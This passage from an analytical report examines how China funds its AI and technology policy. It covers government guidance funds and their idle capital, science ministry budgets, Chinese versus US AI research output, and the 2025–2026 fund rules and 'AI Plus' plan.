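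Shenzhen's guidance fund is the best evidence that a well-run fund can invest large sums. It set up 157 sub-funds in just over two years, and its general manager said that they invested more than 90 billion yuan ($13.6 billion) in 1,723 projects in 2018. If so, one city's sub-funds invested about a third of Acharya and Arnold's upper bound for all 48 funds on their list that year, which is another sign that the bound was not very high. In 2019, Shenzhen published the names of 25 sub-funds it had dropped and 12 it had cut back.

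Luong and colleagues also judge guidance funds "very likely better" than older industrial policy tools, such as cash subsidies and direct state ownership. When a department hands out subsidies, it alone decides who gets them, which invites favoritism. In a fund, professional managers and outside investors also stand to lose money on a bad choice. The fund can also help a company find offices, staff and customers, or apply for other government support.

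This comparison is plausible, but it rests on less evidence than the findings about the funds' weaknesses. Luong and colleagues did not measure the results of subsidies, and many of the favorable statements they quote come from people who ran guidance funds or worked for the governments that sponsored them. The advantage also shrinks when a sponsor guarantees other investors' returns or when all the investors belong to the state. In places that already have plenty of venture capital, a guidance fund may replace private money. A 2014 Chinese study found that new guidance funds reduced the total supply of venture capital in such provinces.

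### How much the shortfall shows

The 43 percent figure covers every sector, and Luong and colleagues define guidance funds broadly enough to include funds for public-private partnerships. They give no separate total for AI, so the figure does not measure how far officials carried out the 2017 AI plan.

The 2021 report's 43 percent figure also dates from soon after a boom in new funds. Most of the funds had opened since 2015, and many were still raising money. The 2019 memo's figure of a third comes from a different source, so the rise to 43 percent does not show that fundraising had improved.

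Wei and colleagues later checked the funds' progress using Zero2IPO's database, which by the end of 2021 listed 1,849 guidance funds with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan. They also interviewed five people in Beijing who knew the funds. Only 26 percent of the funds had reached their target size, while more than 61 percent were still raising money. The number of new funds had peaked in 2016, so many of the funds below target were about five years old, and being new no longer explained much of their shortfall. Counting funds makes the results look worse than counting money would, though, because a small county fund counts as much as a huge national one.

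They also found that only 633 funds, or 34 percent, had made any investment, which they call "even more dire" than the auditors' finding that one in six had made none. The two results are hard to compare because the auditors examined 36 venture capital funds, while Zero2IPO relies on public records and, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, may miss some investments. The true share of inactive funds is therefore probably below two-thirds, but could still be well above one-sixth.

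More than half of the funds that had invested were in eastern China. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in coastal provinces could secure up to 70 percent of a fund's fundraising target from various sources, while some northern governments contributed no more than 10 percent and left the fund's managers to raise the rest.

Guizhou, a poor inland province, planned to become a center for big data. In 2016 its capital, Guiyang, and a national insurance investment fund set up a big data fund that they expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The province's leader, Chen Min'er, left for another post in July 2017, and by 2021 the database showed no investments by the fund. The executive explained that new leaders have little interest in a predecessor's fund and prefer to start their own. Guizhou also had few local companies that needed big data services, so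 the fund had little to invest in.

Some of the idle money comes from local governments that copied the national plan too eagerly. They took the easy step of creating a fund in places where the plan had little chance of working. A researcher at a State Council think tank said in 2016 that when the central government named seven strategic industries, it expected each province to choose the ones that suited it. Instead, every province invested in all seven, because a new field seemed to promise more central money. AI followed the same pattern. Zero2IPO reported in 2019 that many regions had set up AI funds although they had few AI companies, and that some managers then bought into businesses that barely qualified.

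### Indicators for judging the funds later

Because most funds were still young in 2021, Luong and colleagues proposed 19 indicators for tracking their progress. Each indicator pairs a sign of improvement with a sign of failure, usually its opposite.

| Area | Signs of improvement |
|---|---|
| Fundraising | Larger funds, with fewer below 1 billion yuan and more above 5 billion; more investors without government ties; more foreign investors; a smaller gap between target size and capital raised |
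| Investment | More investment in early-stage companies; a smaller gap between capital raised and capital invested; more funds with returns above 1.5 times their contribution; more companies in which investors can sell their stakes; less political influence over decisions |
| Operation and management | Fewer new funds in crowded or unsuitable markets; closure of funds that fail to raise or invest money; cleaner audits; more disclosure; cooperation on large deals; looser investment restrictions; success in competing for talent; more professional managers; more top-tier international managers; a standard system of evaluation |

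China's planning agency had introduced its own scoring system for the funds in 2018. Wei and colleagues report that policy goals, such as attracting outside capital to favored sectors, make up half of a fund's score while it is investing. Financial returns count only when the fund matures, and they then make up 20 percent of the score. A fund could therefore score well under the agency's system while failing CSET's test of strong returns.

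Few of CSET's indicators have a numerical threshold, and none has a deadline. The gap between target size and capital raised is among the easiest to measure, but governments can narrow it without raising any money by setting lower targets, as Shanghai did for its AI fund, or by closing failed funds. Wei and colleagues found that the combined target of newly created funds fell after 2017. The gap between capital raised and capital invested would be a better measure of whether the money reaches companies, but Luong and colleagues had no national total for the amount invested.

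## Budgets, research output and new fund rules, 2020 to 2026

CSET's two studies left gaps that official Chinese documents might fill. Acharya and Arnold had to guess most of the government's research spending, and Luong and colleagues had no national total for what guidance funds had invested. CSET has since published English translations of budgets, fund rules and policy papers relevant to both gaps. Budgets show what a ministry planned to spend, new fund rules show which faults officials want to correct, and policy papers show what officials want others to do. Confirming that the money was spent requires spending records.

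### What the ministries publish

CSET's *Cabinet-Level Departments*, part of an online budget tracker, compiles the 2019 budgets of 24 of the 26 departments directly under the State Council, which total 1.1 trillion yuan ($160 billion). The Ministry of National Defense and the Ministry of State Security do not publish their budgets, and CSET cannot tell whether the other ministries also keep secret budgets. The tracker therefore does not help measure defense research, the least certain part of the 2019 estimate.

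The samples behind that estimate left out a large amount of civilian research money. Neither Acharya and Arnold nor the group at the Institute for Defense Analyses sampled the regular funding of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy's budget was 87.8 billion yuan, nearly as much as those of the Ministry of Science and Technology (57.6 billion) and the NSFC (33.9 billion) combined. AI's share of the academy's regular funding could be higher or lower than in the programs they examined.

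The tracker's summaries need checking against the figures beside them. CSET says the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds more than 18,000 projects a year, with an average award of $85,000. Those awards would total about $1.5 billion, less than a third of the NSFC's budget, so the description probably fits only its main grant program. The NSFC's own budget document (2019) lists its duties as funding basic research, training scientists and organizing expert reviews. We can't tell from an overall budget for this work how much goes to AI.

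### One budget line that mentions AI

The science ministry's budgets for 2019 and 2022 don't itemize about five-sixths of its money for science and technology, though the ministry publishes details as minor as the number of its official cars. For 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) budgeted 48.5 billion yuan of new money for science and technology, but the itemized rows add up to only 7.9 billion. The introduction lists the National Key R&D Programs among the main items, but the budget has no row for them. They probably account for much of the missing 40.6 billion. The 2022 budget has the same gap, with rows for 7.7 billion yuan out of 46.8 billion. In both years, the money without rows probably included a main channel for the 2017 AI plan.

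AI appears in a line of the 2022 budget, in which the Ministry of Science and Technology (2022) set aside 27.5 million yuan ($4.2 million) for basic work at its research institutes. The money was to pay for "development strategy research for new generation artificial intelligence", as well as journal databases, machine translation tools, studies of carbon emissions and statistics on scientific papers. The ministry did not divide it among these tasks. None of the performance targets, which include 15 million journal records and 18 million yuan of revenue, concerns AI.

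This budget line proves that the ministry gave its institutes an AI task and that they could spend at most $4.2 million on it from this source, but it does not prove that they did the work. The task was to advise the government on AI, not to develop it. A keyword search that counted the whole line as AI research would almost certainly overstate the spending.

The ministry also budgeted 1.5 billion yuan in 2022 for the National Fund for Technology Transfer and Commercialization, a guidance fund that invests through sub-funds. It wanted government money to be multiplied at least three times in the sub-funds and ten times in the projects they backed. In 2019 it had budgeted 2.25 billion yuan, on top of 1.47 billion left over under the same heading, even though it had recorded 2.25 billion as "executed" in 2018. If the leftover money dated from 2018, "executed" cannot mean that the money had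 reached the fund, let alone a company. By the start of 2022 the leftover had shrunk to 2.7 million yuan.

### Why a budget is not a record of spending

Each spring the ministry prints what it actually spent the previous year next to its new budget, so readers can check the old plan. In 2018 it planned to spend 39.4 billion yuan of that year's government funding and spent 41.5 billion, about 5 percent more. In 2021 it planned to spend 54.0 billion and spent 47.2 billion, about 13 percent less, so the budget overstated spending by nearly 7 billion yuan, or $1 billion.

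Some of the unspent money carries over into the next year, so adding up several years of total budgets counts some money twice. The ministry entered 2022 with 7.6 billion yuan carried over, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and explained that it had to schedule major projects according to the progress of the research. CSET's tracker uses total budgets, and its figure of 57.6 billion yuan for the ministry in 2019 evidently includes about 7.5 billion left over from 2018.

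Changes in bookkeeping can also look like changes in policy. The ministry budgeted 46 percent more for basic research in 2022 than it had spent in 2021, and attributed most of the increase to reassigning accounts for tasks such as scientific expeditions to the Qinghai-Tibet plateau. The budget for research conditions and services fell by 75 percent for a similar reason.

After a government reorganization in March 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology's research budget could no longer be compared directly with earlier years. The ministry stopped handing out much of the research money it had managed and turned to planning. Trivium China's *MoST R&D budget cut* (2024) records a fall in its research budget from 60.12 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.16 billion in 2024. Over the same year, the central government's research budget rose 10 percent, to 370.8 billion yuan. The NSFC gained the most,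 with an extra 22 billion yuan, or 51 percent. Much of the change was a transfer between agencies, so neither the ministry's budget nor the NSFC's shows the overall trend in science funding on its own.

Sources report the NSFC's budget differently. Trivium China's numbers imply about 65 billion yuan in 2024, whereas CGTN (2026) gives 41.86 billion for the "Natural Science Fund category" in 2026. CGTN describes the 2026 budget as a significant increase, although comparing the two figures would suggest a steep cut. The larger figure probably includes programs that the NSFC took over from the ministry.

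The central government's total is a safer guide to the overall trend. Wang (2026), in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*, reports a 2026 science and technology budget of 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion), up 10 percent. Central spending as a whole was to grow by 5.5 percent, so Beijing is clearly giving science priority. It is harder to tell where the extra money goes. Basic research was to rise 16.3 percent to 116.9 billion yuan, and applied research to fall 13.3 percent to 156.9 billion. Their combined budget would shrink by almost 8 billion yuan, so all of the growth must be under other headings. Some of that growth may be reclassification, given the ministry's experience in 2022, and none of these figures shows AI spending separately.

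### More highly cited papers, but from which cause?

*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (2022), by Acharya and Dunn of CSET, examines research output rather than budgets. It covers two groups of publications from 2010 to 2019, the most-cited 5 percent of AI publications and papers at 13 leading AI conferences. The first group includes preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a journal, because private AI laboratories often publish that way.

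In 2010 Chinese researchers produced half as many of the most cited publications as American researchers. By 2019 the two countries were level. At the conferences, China's share grew from 13 to 31 percent, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent.

Citations among Chinese researchers do not explain the whole rise, since 35 percent of the citations to China's top papers came from outside the country. Cooperation with Americans explains some of it. Joint work made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited papers in 2019, and CSET gives both countries full credit for a joint paper. The two countries also had different strengths, with computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses prominent among China's top papers and new deep learning methods, ethics and safety prominent among America's.

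When China caught up with the United States in AI research depends on the method. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* updated the comparison with a looser threshold, the top 10 percent of papers, and a trained classifier to identify AI research. On that measure, China passed the United States in 2016, but the United States still published more highly cited work in machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2022. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, using different data and a keyword search, had put China ahead in machine learning.

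The 2017 AI plan came too late to explain this success. On the looser measure, China took the lead a year before the plan existed. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* dates influential Chinese investment in the field to more than a decade before the plan. The AI Megaproject's first call came only in October 2018, so hardly any of its results could have appeared in the papers of 2019, let alone the most cited ones.

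Later data alone would not show the plan's effect either, because a trend that was already rising might have continued without a plan. Isolating the effect requires a comparison, such as one between Chinese AI papers and Chinese papers in fields the plan ignored, or between teams that won the new grants and similar teams that narrowly missed them. Comparing China with the United States would not isolate it, because the two countries differ in far more than their AI plans. Papers are also a limited measure of technology. CSET warns that they capture the least about work done by companies and armed forces, which publish less.

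### The 2025 rules for guidance funds

Guidance funds have no comparable measure of output, but officials have said a lot about their problems. The State Council (2025) released *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* on January 7, 2025, and CSET finished its translation that May. Several of the 25 articles address faults that Luong and colleagues described four years earlier.

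| Fault described in 2021 | Response in the Opinions | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Money lay idle | Finance departments are to time their contributions to a fund's investment progress and cash balance (article 7) | An instruction, but with no limit on how long money may lie idle |
| Too many similar funds | A government should not set up two funds for the same industry, and overlapping funds should merge (article 11) | The ban applies "in principle"; mergers are encouraged |
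| Managers feared losses | Evaluators should not judge a fund by the result of a single project or year (article 16) | An instruction; exemption from liability for careful managers is encouraged |
| Quotas kept investment local | Governments should not use funds to lure businesses, and should cut or drop the quotas (article 17) | A ban on the purpose; cutting quotas is encouraged |

The match is close, but it does not show that CSET influenced the State Council. Chinese auditors and economists had made the same complaints, and Luong and colleagues had quoted many of them. The Opinions show that the central government still considered these faults serious in 2025, but not how common they were.

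Article 11 stops one government from creating two funds for the same industry, but the worst duplication had come from many governments copying one another. The State Council relies on supervision to prevent that. Provincial governments are to list the industries that suit them and oversee funds at lower levels, and a county needs approval from a higher level of government to create a new fund.

The rules also bar local governments from borrowing illegally to pay into funds and from forcing state-owned companies and banks to contribute. This protects public finances, but it could make targets harder to reach, because state-owned investors had supplied much of the "social capital" that funds raised. Under Article 25, governments must keep making the contributions they owe to existing funds and avoid a "one-size-fits-all" cleanup. Weak funds may therefore survive longer, although the 2021 report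 counted their closure as a sign of improvement.

The State Council also told departments to write detailed rules, and a year later some of them did. *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* (Ouyang and Zhang, 2026) describes a document that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, issued with three other departments on January 12, 2026. The document bars funds from trading in futures, guaranteeing companies' debts, and disguising loans as equity to build up hidden local debt. It also bars them, with some exceptions, from buying publicly traded shares. On the same day, the NDRC issued trial rules for evaluating the funds. It will release the results "in an appropriate manner", which leaves open whether outsiders will be able to compare funds.

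The written rules have improved, since the central government named the faults and its departments turned general advice into specific prohibitions. This does not establish whether more money reaches companies. The Opinions contain no national totals for target size, capital raised or capital invested, so they cannot show whether the gaps between these amounts have narrowed since the 2021 report.

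The new rules could make the gap between capital raised and capital invested a poorer measure. If finance departments hold back money until a fund needs it, less capital will sit unused in the fund's account, and the gap will shrink without any additional investment. A useful score would have to include the amount invested, not just its ratio to the amount raised. Article 14 may help more directly. It generally bases managers' fees on capital paid in or invested, so managers earn no extra fees by setting a large target that they never reach.

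### Money for technology companies

In May 2025 the central government promised technology companies more finance. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Certain Policy Measures to Accelerate the Construction of the Science and Technology Finance System* (2025) contains 15 measures covering venture capital, bank loans, bonds, insurance and other sources. The ministry and the central bank are to lead regular meetings of the departments involved. The first measure creates a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund but does not state its size. The document sets no deadlines and gives few figures. One is the limit in a trial that lets banks lend up to 80 percent of the price when one technology company buys another.

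Officials gave some figures at a press conference nine days later. According to Zhao (2025), in *Expand Financing Support to Science and Technology Enterprises*, the central bank had raised one lending program from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan. The program lends at low rates to commercial banks, which then lend to companies for research and new equipment. The 800 billion is a ceiling on credit, not an amount spent. About 100 institutions had already issued more than 250 billion yuan in technology bonds, but Zhao does not say how much of the money raised had reached technology companies. A further 380 billion yuan was in signed "investment intentions", an early step between announcement and result.

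Zhao's article gives a figure of more than 4 trillion yuan already invested in strategic emerging industries. This covers all private equity and venture capital funds, including those with no government sponsor, so it does not show how much guidance funds have invested of the 4.76 trillion yuan they had raised by early 2020. Nobody at the press conference gave a separate amount for AI.

Officials acted on at least one of the 15 measures within eight months. In January 2026, Ouyang and Zhang reported the recent launch of a state-backed venture capital guidance fund, apparently the one promised in May. As with Shanghai's AI fund, the launch does not show how much capital the fund has or when it will invest.

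### The "AI Plus" plan

Three months after the finance measures, the State Council (2025) issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, its plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan sets targets for the use of AI, whereas the 2017 targets were for the size of the industry. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

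These deadlines are firmer than anything in the finance measures, but the 70 percent figure is hard to check because the State Council does not say whether it means a share of people, companies or devices sold. The plan also includes no sum of money. It tells officials to "intensify" financial and budget support for AI, use government purchasing and improve how they evaluate state investments in the field.

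The science ministry had a central role in the 2017 AI plan, but the NDRC coordinates AI Plus. Unlike the 2017 plan, AI Plus has no schedule of reviews in its implementation section. It tells regions and departments to adapt the work to local conditions, which may discourage the copying that produced AI funds in places with few AI companies.

Because the targets concern use, China could meet them with little public spending. If people replace their phones with ones that have AI built in, the penetration rate will rise even without government spending. Companies were already selling such products when the State Council wrote the plan. To trace the government's contribution, researchers would need the budgets, purchases and fund investments that ministries and provinces attach to AI Plus, and the amounts they later record as spent.
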